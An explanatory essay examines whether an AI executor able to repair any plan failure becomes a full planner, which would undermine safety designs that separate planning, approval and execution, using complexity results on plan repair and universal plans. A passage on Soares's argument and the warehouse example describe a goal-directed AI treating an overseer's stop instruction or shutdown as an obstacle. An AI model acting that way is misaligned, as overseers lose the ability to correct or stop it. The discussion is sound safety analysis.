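# Whether competence at repairing plans makes an AI executor a full planner

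## The argument and the terms it depends on

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with producing plans. A plan is a sequence or structure of actions meant to lead from a starting state to a goal. The planner is the system that produces the plan, and the executor is the system that carries out an approved plan. Both words can also refer to roles, since one machine may do both jobs. Some proposals for safer AI deliberately give the jobs to different systems.

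A plan has no effects until someone carries it out, so people or other AI systems can first read it, object to parts of it, and approve or reject the whole. If the executor then does only what the plan contains, the approval covers everything that follows. Eric Drexler's open agency model builds on this. In it, generative models (systems such as large language models, which produce varied outputs on request) propose many plans, other systems criticize the proposals and help people choose, and still others carry out the chosen plan as a bounded task with a schedule and a budget. Plans pass between stages as written descriptions that people can inspect. The open agency model separates these roles but allows equally capable systems to fill all of them. The background is Drexler's earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described advanced AI as a collection of services, including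 planning, rather than as the usual single agent with its own aims.

An executor that stops whenever a plan fails is of limited use, so designers would like it to work around at least some failures. The objection is that an executor able to work around *any* failure must know about as much about the world as the planner does and compare options about as well. The executor would then be a second planner, and the people in charge would not have read its plans.

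### Plans, world models and search

In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe planning as relying on a model for predicting what may happen if the system performs certain actions, and on a search over alternatives.

The predictive model, often called a world model, is information that lets one predict what each action does in each state. In the textbook's simplest setting, it is a mathematical function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. If γ(*s*, *a*) has no value, the action is impossible in that state. A plan is a finite list of actions. One can test it without executing it by applying γ to the initial state and the first action, then to the resulting state and the second action, and so on to the end of the list. The plan is a solution if every action along the way is possible and the last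 state is a goal state.

This setting assumes that nothing changes unless the acting system changes it, that every action has one predictable outcome, and that the system always knows the current state. Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge that few if any real environments meet these conditions. People still use models with these assumptions because they are much simpler to build and reason with, and some of the errors they cause are tolerable.

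The textbook distinguishes descriptive models, which specify what an action achieves, from operational models, which specify how to perform it. Someone planning to fetch a book needs to know only which shelf holds it, whether the shelf is within reach and whether they have a free hand. To take the book down, they also need to know where to put their fingers, and perhaps what to do about a person standing in the way. A world model is descriptive. Every executor needs operational knowledge, and the dispute is over how much descriptive knowledge it also needs.

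Search means comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. The number of courses grows quickly with their length. If five actions are possible at every step, there are 25 courses of two steps and nearly ten million of ten. Planning programs have many ways to rule out bad courses without examining each one, but they still have to compare the courses that remain.

A system's lookahead is the number of future steps it takes into account when it chooses an action. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, set out a scale of "planning horizons". An agent at the bottom of the scale does not consider the future at all, and a "greedy or myopic" agent looks one step ahead. Other agents look a fixed number of steps ahead, like a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment, or as far as the goal turns out to require. A system can also plan a short stretch, carry out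 part of it, observe the result and plan again. Ghallab and colleagues call this a receding horizon and warn that the system may end up in a situation from which it can no longer reach the goal.

### Execution, repair and replanning

An executor can be very simple. The textbook gives a procedure of a few lines, Run-Plan, that observes the current state, takes the next action off the list and checks whether that action is possible. If it is, Run-Plan performs the action and repeats these steps until the list is empty. If it is not, Run-Plan reports failure. The procedure has to recognize when an action is possible, but it never has to work out what the action will lead to or compare anything.

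Executors nearly as simple do useful work where engineers have made the surroundings predictable. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, gives the example of Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics. When an order arrives, software sends the closest robot to the right shelving unit. The robot follows bar-code stickers on the warehouse floor, slides under the unit, lifts it and carries it to a human worker. LaValle (2020), in *Execution*, separates planning from execution further, so that the machine has no more contact with the planner once it has its plan. LaValle prefers plans that already provide for new information, so that nobody needs to update them during execution.

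In other cases, the world no longer matches the plan. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a comparison of repair methods for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones, this usually happens because an outside event or another agent has removed something that an action depended on. The executor, or whoever is in charge of it, can then either repair the plan, which means changing it so that it reaches its goal again, or replan, which means making a new plan from the current state without having to keep any of the old one.

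Plan repair overlaps with planning. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, cites a definition of repair as removing whatever obstructs the plan and adding actions that make it valid again. Adding actions is much like planning. The same paper describes a system called SS-Replan, which first looks for a solution that keeps the unexecuted remainder of the old plan, with the same order of actions, objects and grasps. If it finds none before a time limit, it relaxes this requirement.

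In practice, repair differs from replanning in how much of the old plan survives. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, made similarity between the old and new plans a criterion in its own right. One can measure the opposite, plan distance, by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, penalizes each unit of that distance, because human overseers may have approved the old plan and other agents may be relying on it. In a benchmark of travel-planning agents that Tewari cites, repair changed one or two slots of an itinerary, while replanning changed six to nine. Tewari also allows for giving up on the goal or handing the problem to a human.

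### A locked door in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot has an approved plan with four actions: pick up a box in room A, drive to room B, drive on to room C, and set the box down. The robot reaches B with the box but finds the door to C locked. Neither remaining action can go ahead, since the robot must reach C to set the box down there. Tewari calls a broken action plus everything that depends on it the "validation footprint". When each action depends on the one before, as here, a failure puts the rest of the plan in doubt.

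The table lists the robot's four options from least to most demanding. Reporting back is not strictly a repair, because it leaves the plan unchanged and passes the problem to someone else.

| Response | What the robot must know | What it must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Report back | That the next action is impossible | Nothing |
| Try again | The same, plus when to stop trying | Nothing |
| Take a listed detour | Which detour the list gives for this door, and whether it is open | Nothing, or a few entries on the list |
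| Find a key | What keys do, where this one is, how to get it, what to do with the box meanwhile | Many possible courses of action |

Suppose the listed detour runs through a room D. The robot replaces "drive from B to C" with "drive from B to D" and "drive from D to C". Removing one action and adding two gives a plan distance of three. Someone thought of the detour in advance and presumably checked that it was acceptable.

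Getting the key requires a plan of its own. Suppose the key hangs in an office beyond room A, and the robot needs its gripper free to take it. The robot must set the box down in B, drive back to A, drive to the office, take the key, return to A, return to B, unlock the door and pick the box up again. Only then can it perform the two actions left in the approved plan. Unlocking the door is the seventh of these eight new actions. A robot that looked only one step ahead, and favored whatever brought the box closer to C, would never put the box down and drive away from C.

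The key repair also keeps both remaining approved actions. Someone who checked only that those actions were still there might overlook an unapproved trip to an office and the use of a key that may open other doors. The door may also have been locked for a reason, and the robot could know how to fetch a key without knowing whether it should.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the objection to separating planner and executor runs as follows.

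1. Failures can be of any kind.
2. Fixing any failure requires predicting the effects of actions.
3. Fixing any failure also requires searching among alternatives.
4. A system that does both is a planner.
5. So separating the roles adds little safety.

Ordinary experience with machines outside the laboratory supports step 1. Lascarides's university lecture *Planning and acting in the real world* gives "unbounded indeterminacy" as the reason a system has to keep checking whether things are going to plan. Ghallab and colleagues make the same point in the textbook: plans are expected to fail in open, changing environments, and the planner may not know all the contingencies in advance. Their earlier paper, *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014), describes the management of the car port at Bremen, which has over 120,000 storage places. The top-level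 plan is always the same six actions, from unloading the cars to delivering them, and is easy to write down. The difficulty is all at the lower levels, where cars get damaged, storage areas become unavailable and trucks arrive late. An overseer who approved the six actions would have approved very little of what the port went on to do.

Step 1 also assumes that the executor is supposed to fix every failure itself and not hand any back. The argument therefore does not cover Run-Plan, which encounters failures of every kind but fixes none of them.

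Step 2 is that such an executor needs a world model as broad as the range of failures it must repair. A robot that retries the door, or takes a detour from the list, need not predict much, because whoever wrote the list did the predicting beforehand. When nobody foresaw the failure, the robot has to make the predictions itself. To see that a key would solve the problem, it has to know what keys do to locked doors, and since the next failure may involve a wet floor or a missing label, it needs comparable knowledge about those.

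The robot needs more than prediction to choose a repair. It could fetch the key, wait for a colleague, push the door or carry the box back to A, and most of the possible sequences of its actions would not achieve its goal. Step 3 is the claim that the robot has to compare some of these sequences before it acts. Trying them out instead would be a poor substitute where mistakes are serious or impossible to undo. A New Caledonian crow in Nau's slides shows this kind of competence. It fails to get a bucket out of a vertical pipe with a piece of wire, then bends the wire into a hook and succeeds. Nau uses the crow to illustrate deliberation, in contrast to the Kiva robots and their stickers.

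Step 4 follows almost by definition. If planning is prediction plus search, then a system that predicts and searches to repair a plan is planning. In their 2014 paper, Ghallab and colleagues say that planning "means synthesizing or repairing a plan". They use "execution" only for functions that involve no deliberation, and call a system that refines, monitors and repairs its plans as it goes an "actor". On that usage, a system that can repair any part of a plan is not just an executor. They wanted to move planning from the laboratory into working robots, and they drew no conclusion about safety.

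Step 5 concludes that if the executor can produce plans as good as the planner's, the people who approved the original plan have approved only one of the plans the system may carry out.

The closest published argument is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) starts from the same fact, that the world keeps upsetting plans, and infers that a system that still succeeds at long tasks is probably a "robust generalist wrench-remover", meaning that it keeps turning back toward some target whatever gets in the way. Soares says that the system "wants" the target in a behaviorist sense, which describes the outcomes it brings about and not its inner states. Soares adds that the target need not be the one its developers intended, and that people who try to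 shut the system down are then another obstacle. Soares was writing about AI systems in general and did not discuss a split between planner and executor, but the same reasoning would place the danger in whichever part overcomes the obstacles.

### Four things "planner" can mean

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the word "planner", which people use for at least four properties: having a world model, running a search, having authority to change the plan, and having goals of one's own. A system can have some of these without the others.

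Step 2 concerns having a world model. A simulator of the warehouse has one and could correctly predict that the door would open if the robot used the key, but something else would first have to propose using the key.

Step 3 requires a search. The search can be small, as when a robot picks the shortest of five listed detours, or it can cover millions of sequences. Step 4 names the combination of the world model and the search. All of this concerns what the executor can do.

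Authority is what a system is permitted to do, and steps 1 to 4 leave it out. The warehouse could install a robot able to work out the trip to the office, then forbid the robot to go. The robot would send its new plan back as a proposal and wait. It would be a planner under step 4, because it would have a world model and run a search, but it would have no more authority over the plan than Run-Plan has. Step 5 brings in authority because it is about safety, which depends on what the executor will do. It also raises the question of whether limits on authority hold against a capable system.

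Goals of one's own are the hardest of the four to pin down. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, splits an agent into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and planning capacity, which different systems could supply. It describes planning capacity as a function that takes a goal and a description of the choice and returns an action that serves the goal. Google Maps does this for journeys without having a destination of its own. The essay also describes an "agentic tool", such as an employee who builds a website to a brief. The employee may not know all the reasons for the job but works out how to handle difficulties as they arise, which is close to the role of the executor here. The essay cautions that it could conceivably be hard to build strong general planning capacity without unintentionally introducing some goal-directed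 tendency.

Soares expects search and goals to arrive together, at least in systems that succeed at long tasks in a world full of surprises. A comment posted under his essay argues that they can be separate. If a system "wants" X only in the sense that, when prompted for X, it proposes strategies and adapts them to obstacles, then a different prompt will change what it wants. In the warehouse example, the disagreement is about what happens when an overseer tells the robot, halfway to the office, to forget about the box. The robot stops if its goal lies in the instruction, but if it has come to pursue delivered boxes for their own sake, it treats the new instruction as another obstacle, like a locked door.

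Two replies to the argument are meant to show that the executor need not become a planner in the sense of step 4. One gives the executor a narrow repair vocabulary, a fixed set of changes that it may make to a plan. The warehouse robot, for example, might be allowed only to try again, take a listed detour or report back. Failures may still come in every kind, but this reply rejects the assumption in step 1 that the executor has to fix them all. Steps 2 and 3 then give much less support to the conclusion, because both are about what it takes to fix *any* failure, and the robot no longer needs to know what keys do. How much prediction and search the executor still needs depends on what is in the vocabulary and whether it may make several changes in sequence.

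The other reply limits lookahead and mainly targets step 3. The executor may face any failure and may have a broad world model, but it compares only courses of action that are one or a few steps long. It could still see that a detour through D gets the box to C in two moves, but a trip to the office, where the door opens only at the seventh action, would be out of its range. The reply also bears on step 2, because an executor that looks two steps ahead needs predictions that hold for two steps. A design can reasonably have a planner that looks far ahead and an executor that does not. Poole and Mackworth point out that modules of one robot can have different horizons. In their example, delivering coffee to a particular person takes however many steps are needed, while planning for a fixed number of hours has a set limit.

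Both replies address what the executor knows and how it compares options, but not its authority or its goals. One could also accept steps 1 to 4 and dispute only step 5, by arguing that separate roles were meant to limit what the executor may do without asking, however well it can plan.

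## Complexity proofs on plan repair and stored responses

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Researchers can use it to test one part of the objection, the claim that an executor able to fix any failure must search as well as a planner does. Since the late 1980s, they have compared how hard it is to repair a plan with how hard it is to make one. They have also debated whether a machine could avoid searching during execution by storing a response to every situation in advance.

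### Planning in STRIPS

Most of the proofs use propositional STRIPS, a simple notation that takes its name from a planning program of 1971. A planning problem in this notation has four parts:

- a finite set of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment
- a finite set of operators, which are the possible actions
- an initial state, which is the set of facts that are true at the start
- a goal, which lists facts that must be true at the end and facts that must be false

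An operator's preconditions are the facts that must be true and the facts that must be false for the action to be possible. Its effects are the facts that the action makes true and the facts that it makes false. The operators therefore define the function γ of the textbook model. If state *S* meets the preconditions of action *a*, then γ(*S*, *a*) is *S* plus the facts that *a* makes true, minus the facts that *a* makes false. Otherwise γ(*S*, *a*) is undefined.

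Eleven facts are enough to describe the locked-door case. Four give the robot's position (room A, B or C, or the office), and three give the box's position on the floor of A, B or C. The other four are that the robot is holding the box, the robot is holding the key, the key is in the office, and the door is locked. The table shows five of the operators.

| Action | Must be true | Must be false | Becomes true | Becomes false |
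|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up box in A | Robot in A, box in A | Holding box, holding key | Holding box | Box in A |
| Drive from B to C | Robot in B | Door locked | Robot in C | Robot in B |
| Set box down in C | Robot in C, holding box | | Box in C | Holding box |
| Take key | Robot in office, key in office | Holding box | Holding key | Key in office |
| Unlock door | Robot in B, holding key | | | Door locked, holding key (it stays in the lock) |

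The planner assumed that three facts were true at the start: the robot was in A, the box was in A, and the key was in the office. The goal is to have the box in C. In reality, the door was also locked. The first two actions of the approved plan still work, but this one extra fact leaves "drive from B to C" with no defined result, so the plan fails.

Eleven facts allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, including impossible ones where the robot is in two rooms at once. A computer could go through all of these in an instant, but forty facts allow more than a trillion states.

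### How hard planning is

Complexity theorists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They call this polynomial time, and the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside NP and NP inside PSPACE, but nobody has proved that any two of the three differ.

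A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. NP-complete problems are defined the same way for NP.

Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) build on this result and add that only severe restrictions on the operators make planning easier. Bylander considered STRIPS impoverished compared with the notations of working planners, but planning is at least as hard in any richer notation that can express every STRIPS problem.

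Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan can be extremely long. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, by Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, gives an example that amounts to a row of switches. The first switch can flip at any time, but any other switch can flip only when the one just before it is on and all earlier ones are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. Two switches take three moves, three take seven, and each further switch roughly doubles the number. With 20 switches, the shortest plan has more than a million actions.

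### A repairer can do a planner's work

Nebel and Koehler asked whether changing an existing plan is easier than making a new one. In their formulation, the input is a planning problem, an old plan for some other problem and a number *k*, and the task is to decide whether some plan solves the new problem while keeping at least *k* steps of the old one. If the old plan is empty and *k* is zero, this is ordinary planning, so plan modification cannot be easier than planning in general. It is also no harder in general, since both are PSPACE-complete. A method can guess which old steps to keep and then guess the new plan one action at a time, and it needs little memory because it can discard each state after moving to the next.

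An empty plan leaves nothing to repair, so the first half of this result has little to do with executors. Nebel and Koehler also proved a more relevant one, about a repairer that receives a working plan for a problem that differs from the new one by a single goal fact. The short proof in their appendix shows how to turn such a repairer into a planner:

1. Start with an empty goal. The empty plan achieves it.
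2. Add one fact from the real goal, and ask the repairer to change the current plan so that it achieves the larger goal.
3. Add the next fact to the goal, hand over the plan that came back, and ask again.
4. Stop when the goal is complete. The latest plan solves the original problem.

This takes at most one request for each fact in the goal. If the repairer reports that no plan exists, the original problem has no solution, because a plan for the whole goal would also achieve the part requested. The person or program making the requests never predicts an effect or compares two courses of action.

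Suppose the goal is to have the box in C and the robot back in A, and the door is locked from the start. The first request adds "box in C" to an empty goal. The shortest plan the repairer could return has ten actions and begins with a trip to the office for the key. The second request adds "robot in A", and the repairer only has to append two drives. Nearly all of the difficulty can thus come from adding one fact.

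It follows that wherever planning is PSPACE-hard or NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in the class), so is repair after a one-fact change to the goal. Nebel and Koehler say the same holds after a one-fact change to the initial state, as happened in the warehouse. It also holds if the repairer may discard as much of the old plan as it likes. They measure the repairer's time against the size of the planning problem and ignore the length of the old plan, since otherwise a very long old plan could make a slow repairer look fast.

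This is good support for step 3 of the argument, that fixing any failure requires search. But the proof needs a repairer that accepts *every* one-fact change, including changes to an empty plan. An executor that only receives approved plans, and only has to handle their usual failures, might not be usable as a planner in this way. The proof also has no bearing on step 2, that the executor needs a broad world model, because every repairer in these proofs is given the list of operators, which is a complete and correct world model.

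### When keeping approved steps makes repair harder

Overseers would generally like a repair to leave most of the approved plan in place. This requirement can make the executor's job harder, even though it might seem to leave less to work out. Nebel and Koehler proved that for one class of problems, planning takes only polynomial time, while deciding whether enough of the old plan can be kept is NP-complete.

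The construction uses the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Each instance has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause.

In the planning version, each variable starts with two facts, "true is available" and "false is available". The old plan erases both facts for every variable and then performs some closing actions. The new goal is for every variable to have a value and for every clause to hold, and the actions that achieve it are possible only after the closing actions. Planning from scratch is easy, because the planner can skip the erasing and go straight to the closing actions. Both values are then still available for every variable, so the planner can satisfy any clause.

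Repair is harder when the repairer may delete only as many steps as there are variables. For each variable, it must delete exactly one of the two erasing steps. The values that survive must satisfy all the clauses at once, so choosing which steps to delete requires solving the satisfiability problem. This holds even if the old and new goals differ by only one fact.

However, if planning is already NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, requiring repairs to keep old steps does not move repair into a harder class. Nebel and Koehler also found no example of repair moving into a harder class when the old steps can be rearranged freely. Plan distance, as used in the warehouse example, ignores order too. But when repairs must keep the order, a rule like "change as little as possible" may help the people who review the repair without making the executor any simpler.

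A designer also cannot get around the problem by having a simple module decide what to keep before a planner fills the gaps, because finding the largest part of the old plan that can be kept is itself PSPACE-hard. Nebel and Koehler conclude that "plan generation and plan modification cannot be separated".

### The old plan as a hint

Liberatore, in *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, dropped the requirement to keep any of the old plan and treated it as a hint. A planner can ignore a hint, so having one cannot make the problem harder. Liberatore proved that it also does not make the problem easier in the worst case, even if the old and new problems differ by only one fact in the initial state.

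The proof takes an arbitrary planning problem and adds a shortcut. In the warehouse, the shortcut could be a conveyor belt that carries the box straight to C as long as it has power. The old plan has one action, "start the belt". Then the power fails, and no action can restore it. The robot must now move the box some other way, and the old plan contains no information about doors or keys, so the robot is left with the original planning problem.

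A better planner could not have left a more useful plan either. In a second version of the proof, no other action is possible while the belt has power, so "start the belt" is the only possible plan.

Liberatore's next result is better news for those who want to separate the roles. A planner can leave more behind than a plan. If the new problem can differ from the old one by at most a fixed number of facts, the number of possible new problems is polynomial. Someone can work through them all beforehand and store the answers in a table. With 100 facts, there are 4,950 ways to change two of them and 161,700 ways to change three. The executor would then look up the answer while the planner, with as much time as it liked, had done the searching. (Liberatore's table records only whether a plan exists. Storing the plans could take far more room.)

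The table soon becomes too large, because there are about 17 trillion ways to change ten facts out of 100. If the initial state and goal may change without limit, no polynomial-size table or library of plans makes the question fast to answer in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of P and NP. NP covers questions of the form "is there an *x* with this property?" The next level includes questions of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* has this property?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "every". The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, further alternations add no new problems. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

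### A response for every situation

Schoppers (1987) had already taken the idea of stored answers further in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. He proposed that a planner should specify a reaction for each situation a robot might meet, rather than commit the robot to one course of events. An executor with such a universal plan would never need to repair it, because it would check its situation after every action and do whatever the plan prescribed. If universal plans were practical for any task, an executor could recover from every failure without searching.

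In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that they are not. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions and counted how many there are. A robot with *n* yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. Even if it only chooses between acting and not acting, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ universal plans, or about 4.3 billion for five sensors and about 18 quintillion for six.

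Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store these plans. Each gate in a circuit has two inputs and is one of 16 types, so with *g* gates, *n* sensors and *a* possible actions there are at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits. There are far fewer small circuits than universal plans, so most universal plans need on the order of 2ⁿ gates, which is about a billion for 30 sensors.

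Ginsberg also gave an example of a repair that is hard to store in advance. Someone is trying to put one block on top of another, but a baby keeps moving the first block while they fetch the second. After a while, the person might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The sensible response depends on many details, including whose baby it is.

Ginsberg did not object to planning for all reasonably likely contingencies. But a designer who does so must either expect the machine to replan when something unlikely happens or accept a permanent limit on its abilities. Designers of executors face the same choice. The objection to separating the roles applies to executors that are expected to replan, and is much weaker against those whose limits are accepted.

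Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that stored reactions trade space for time, and that a timely response is worth the extra space. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that the counting argument covers arbitrary functions, whereas most tasks, including vision, are not arbitrary functions. The same argument would imply that vision is impossible, because most functions of a million pixels need enormous circuits.

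Chapman supported this with a program called Blockhead. One of Ginsberg's examples was to stack nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", which involves over 362,880 situations. Blockhead copies any stack of labeled blocks, and Chapman demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decisions come from a circuit of 152 gates, which directs a visual system that tracks a few marked places, such as the next block to copy and the top of the pile covering the block it needs. Blockhead has no world model and never looks ahead, yet it acts correctly in every arrangement.

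In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) pointed out that Ginsberg had assumed independent sensors, whereas real facts constrain one another. In Blocks World, the standard test domain of toy blocks, *N* blocks have roughly *N*ᴺ arrangements, but universal plans grow only as *N*³. For nine blocks, these formulas give about 387 million and 729. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables, so one rule about "the block on top of the one I need" covers every pair of blocks.

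These replies show that universal plans need not *always* be enormous. However, as Nebel and Koehler note, planning in Blocks World is easy if the plan does not have to be the shortest possible. One can unstack everything and build the goal from the bottom up. Small stored plans for such a domain therefore replace little search. Blockhead could not help with the baby, and Chapman conceded that its more complex predecessor, Pengi, was specific to one domain and could not recognize some kinds of novel situation.

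### Universal plans cannot be small, fast and complete

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) then examined, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, whether clever encoding could also keep universal plans small in hard domains. Their later paper with Haslum includes a revised version of this work. They call a universal plan complete if following it leads to the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, universal plans cannot in general be complete while also having polynomial size and choosing each action in polynomial time.

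The proof again uses satisfiability. For each number *n*, the researchers construct one planning domain that covers every formula with *n* variables and three variables per clause. One kind of action gives a variable a value, which can happen only once for each variable. The other marks a clause as satisfied when one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to mark every possible clause. To represent a particular formula, the researchers start with every clause outside the formula already marked. The goal is then reachable exactly when the formula has a solution, and no plan needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions.

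A small, fast and complete universal plan for this domain would make it possible to decide whether any formula with *n* variables is satisfiable, by following the plan for at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps and checking whether it reaches the goal. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if a single polynomial-size advice string for each *n* were enough to do this in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

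The theorem applies however people build the universal plan. Jonsson and colleagues say that it still holds when the plan uses Schoppers's variables, and it would also cover a neural network that turns observations into actions without explicit search. It holds even for simple domains, such as those in which actions have at most two preconditions and never make a fact false.

Designers can have completeness if they give up either small size or speed. A table of the best action for every state, arranged so that the executor checks one fact at a time, is fast but exponentially large. A small program can instead find a shortest plan from the current state, perform the first action and then start over, but it may be very slow. This program is a planner that replans at every step. It needs shortest plans because otherwise it could undo its own progress, for instance by switching something on and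 off forever.

Jonsson and colleagues also found an exception. If every action can be undone, an executor can move at random among the states it can reach, and it will almost certainly find the goal if a path exists. Such an executor is small, chooses each action quickly and never looks more than one step ahead, even though planning in these reversible domains is still PSPACE-complete in general. The drawback is the number of steps. For a reversible warehouse with 11 facts, the paper's bound requires about 43 billion steps before one can be 90% confident that the goal is unreachable. An executor therefore has to search only if it must fix failures in a reasonable number of actions.

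AI systems have recently settled several old questions in complexity theory, so the assumptions behind these theorems may now have been proved. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP≠VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that researchers had considered a warmup for proving P≠NP itself since the late 1970s.

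P versus NP was still open on November 28, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that three proven barriers rule out whole families of approaches to it. If P equaled NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so a proof that the hierarchy does not collapse would also prove P≠NP. The assumption that it does not collapse therefore remains unproved too.

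The results on repair need no unproved assumption. Bylander's theorem, Nebel and Koehler's conversion of a repairer into a planner, and Liberatore's result about hints each compare the difficulty of one problem with that of another. If someone found a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, planning and unrestricted repair would both become easy, but a universal repairer could still do a planner's work.

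### Worst cases and ordinary failures

These results all concern the worst case over every problem expressible in the notation. PSPACE-completeness means that some repairs are very hard, but the proofs construct those repairs using artificial devices, such as the belt that loses power, that a particular warehouse may never contain. No planner solves all planning problems quickly, so a real planner and a real executor could both fall far short of solving the general problem, and the planner could still be much better than the executor.

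Changing a plan may also be easy if the problem has the right structure. Nebel and Koehler mention factories that plan how to manufacture new products by adapting the plans for similar ones, which saves a lot of work because similar designs lead to similar plans. Bylander proved that when the old and new problems are similar, modification is in some sense easier on average than planning, although Nebel and Koehler question the assumptions about what an average problem looks like.

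They also ran their own experiments. One used SPA, a program that searches for a plan by adding and removing steps and can start from nothing or from an old plan. The task was to build a stack of eight blocks. When the old and new problems differed only in the number of blocks, changing an old plan never took longer than planning from scratch. When some of the blocks also started out on top of others, the results became erratic, and changing an old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as planning from scratch.

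A second program, MRL, always lost time by reusing plans in Blocks World but gained time in a domain of email commands. Planning from scratch took about equally long in the two domains, and so did modifying an old plan. The difference came from matching objects in the old plan to objects in the new problem. This is easy with messages and mailboxes but harder in Blocks World, where any block could correspond to any other. An executor that repairs the plan it is carrying out already knows which object is which, so the time spent on matching is more relevant to plan libraries than to execution.

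A recent comparison more closely resembles a failure during execution. Saetti and Scala (2025) write in *Optimally stable plan repair* that repair is widely agreed to be often much more effective than replanning in practice. They took problems from a 2018 planning competition, together with a plan for each, and disrupted the initial states by performing one, two or five random actions. They then gave programs 30 minutes per attempt to find either a new lowest-cost plan or the plan closest to the old one.

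With A*, a standard search method run here without any estimate of the distance to the goal, repair solved 193 of the 318 problems and replanning solved 181. Repair lost its advantage as the disruption grew. It solved 75 problems to replanning's 60 after one random action, 65 to 62 after two, and 53 to 59 after five. With Delfi, the planner that had won the competition, replanning solved more problems overall, 243 to 222. Saetti and Scala suggest that after a large disruption, repair wastes effort on old actions that no longer help.

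Repair reliably produced plans closer to the old ones. In a domain based on the card game Spider, the average distance between A*'s plan and the old plan was 1.7 with repair and 29.3 with replanning.

The advantage of repair after small disruptions does not show that an executor that handles only small failures needs less ability than the planner, because a full planner did the repairs. Saetti and Scala rewrote each repair problem as an ordinary planning problem in which the cost of a plan is its distance from the old one, then gave it to A* or Delfi. Repair was sometimes faster than replanning, but the same programs did both. Testing how little ability an executor needs would require restricting the executor itself, for instance by limiting the number of changes it may make.

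## Proofs that general competence requires a world model

The complexity proofs don't settle whether an executor able to fix any failure needs a broad world model, which is step 2 of the argument. Some machines, such as Chapman's Blockhead, do well without one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks reasoned that the world is its own best model, and proposed that all intelligent behavior could come from machines that react directly to their surroundings.

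Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can see its choices can work out approximately what each action does in each state. The agent's behavior therefore contains a world model, whether or not its designers put one in.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

In the STRIPS warehouse, every action had exactly one result. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an action have several possible results, each with its own probability. Suppose the door from B to C is unlocked but sticks, and a push opens it 70% of the time. The transition probability *P* for "push the door, and it opens" is then 0.7. A world model in this setting is a table of estimates for all these probabilities, with a known limit on the error.

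The team assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent always sees the current state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

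The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and a goal may offer a choice between sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to an executor's situation, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine. It can either carry out a series of repair steps, each of which has to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

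The failure rate *δ* is relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies to agents that satisfy the same limit *δ* on every goal up to depth *n*.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot will push the sticking door ten times, returning to the closed door after each push. Before it starts, it must flash a green or red light. It achieves its goal if it flashes green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it flashes red and the door opens more than *k* times.

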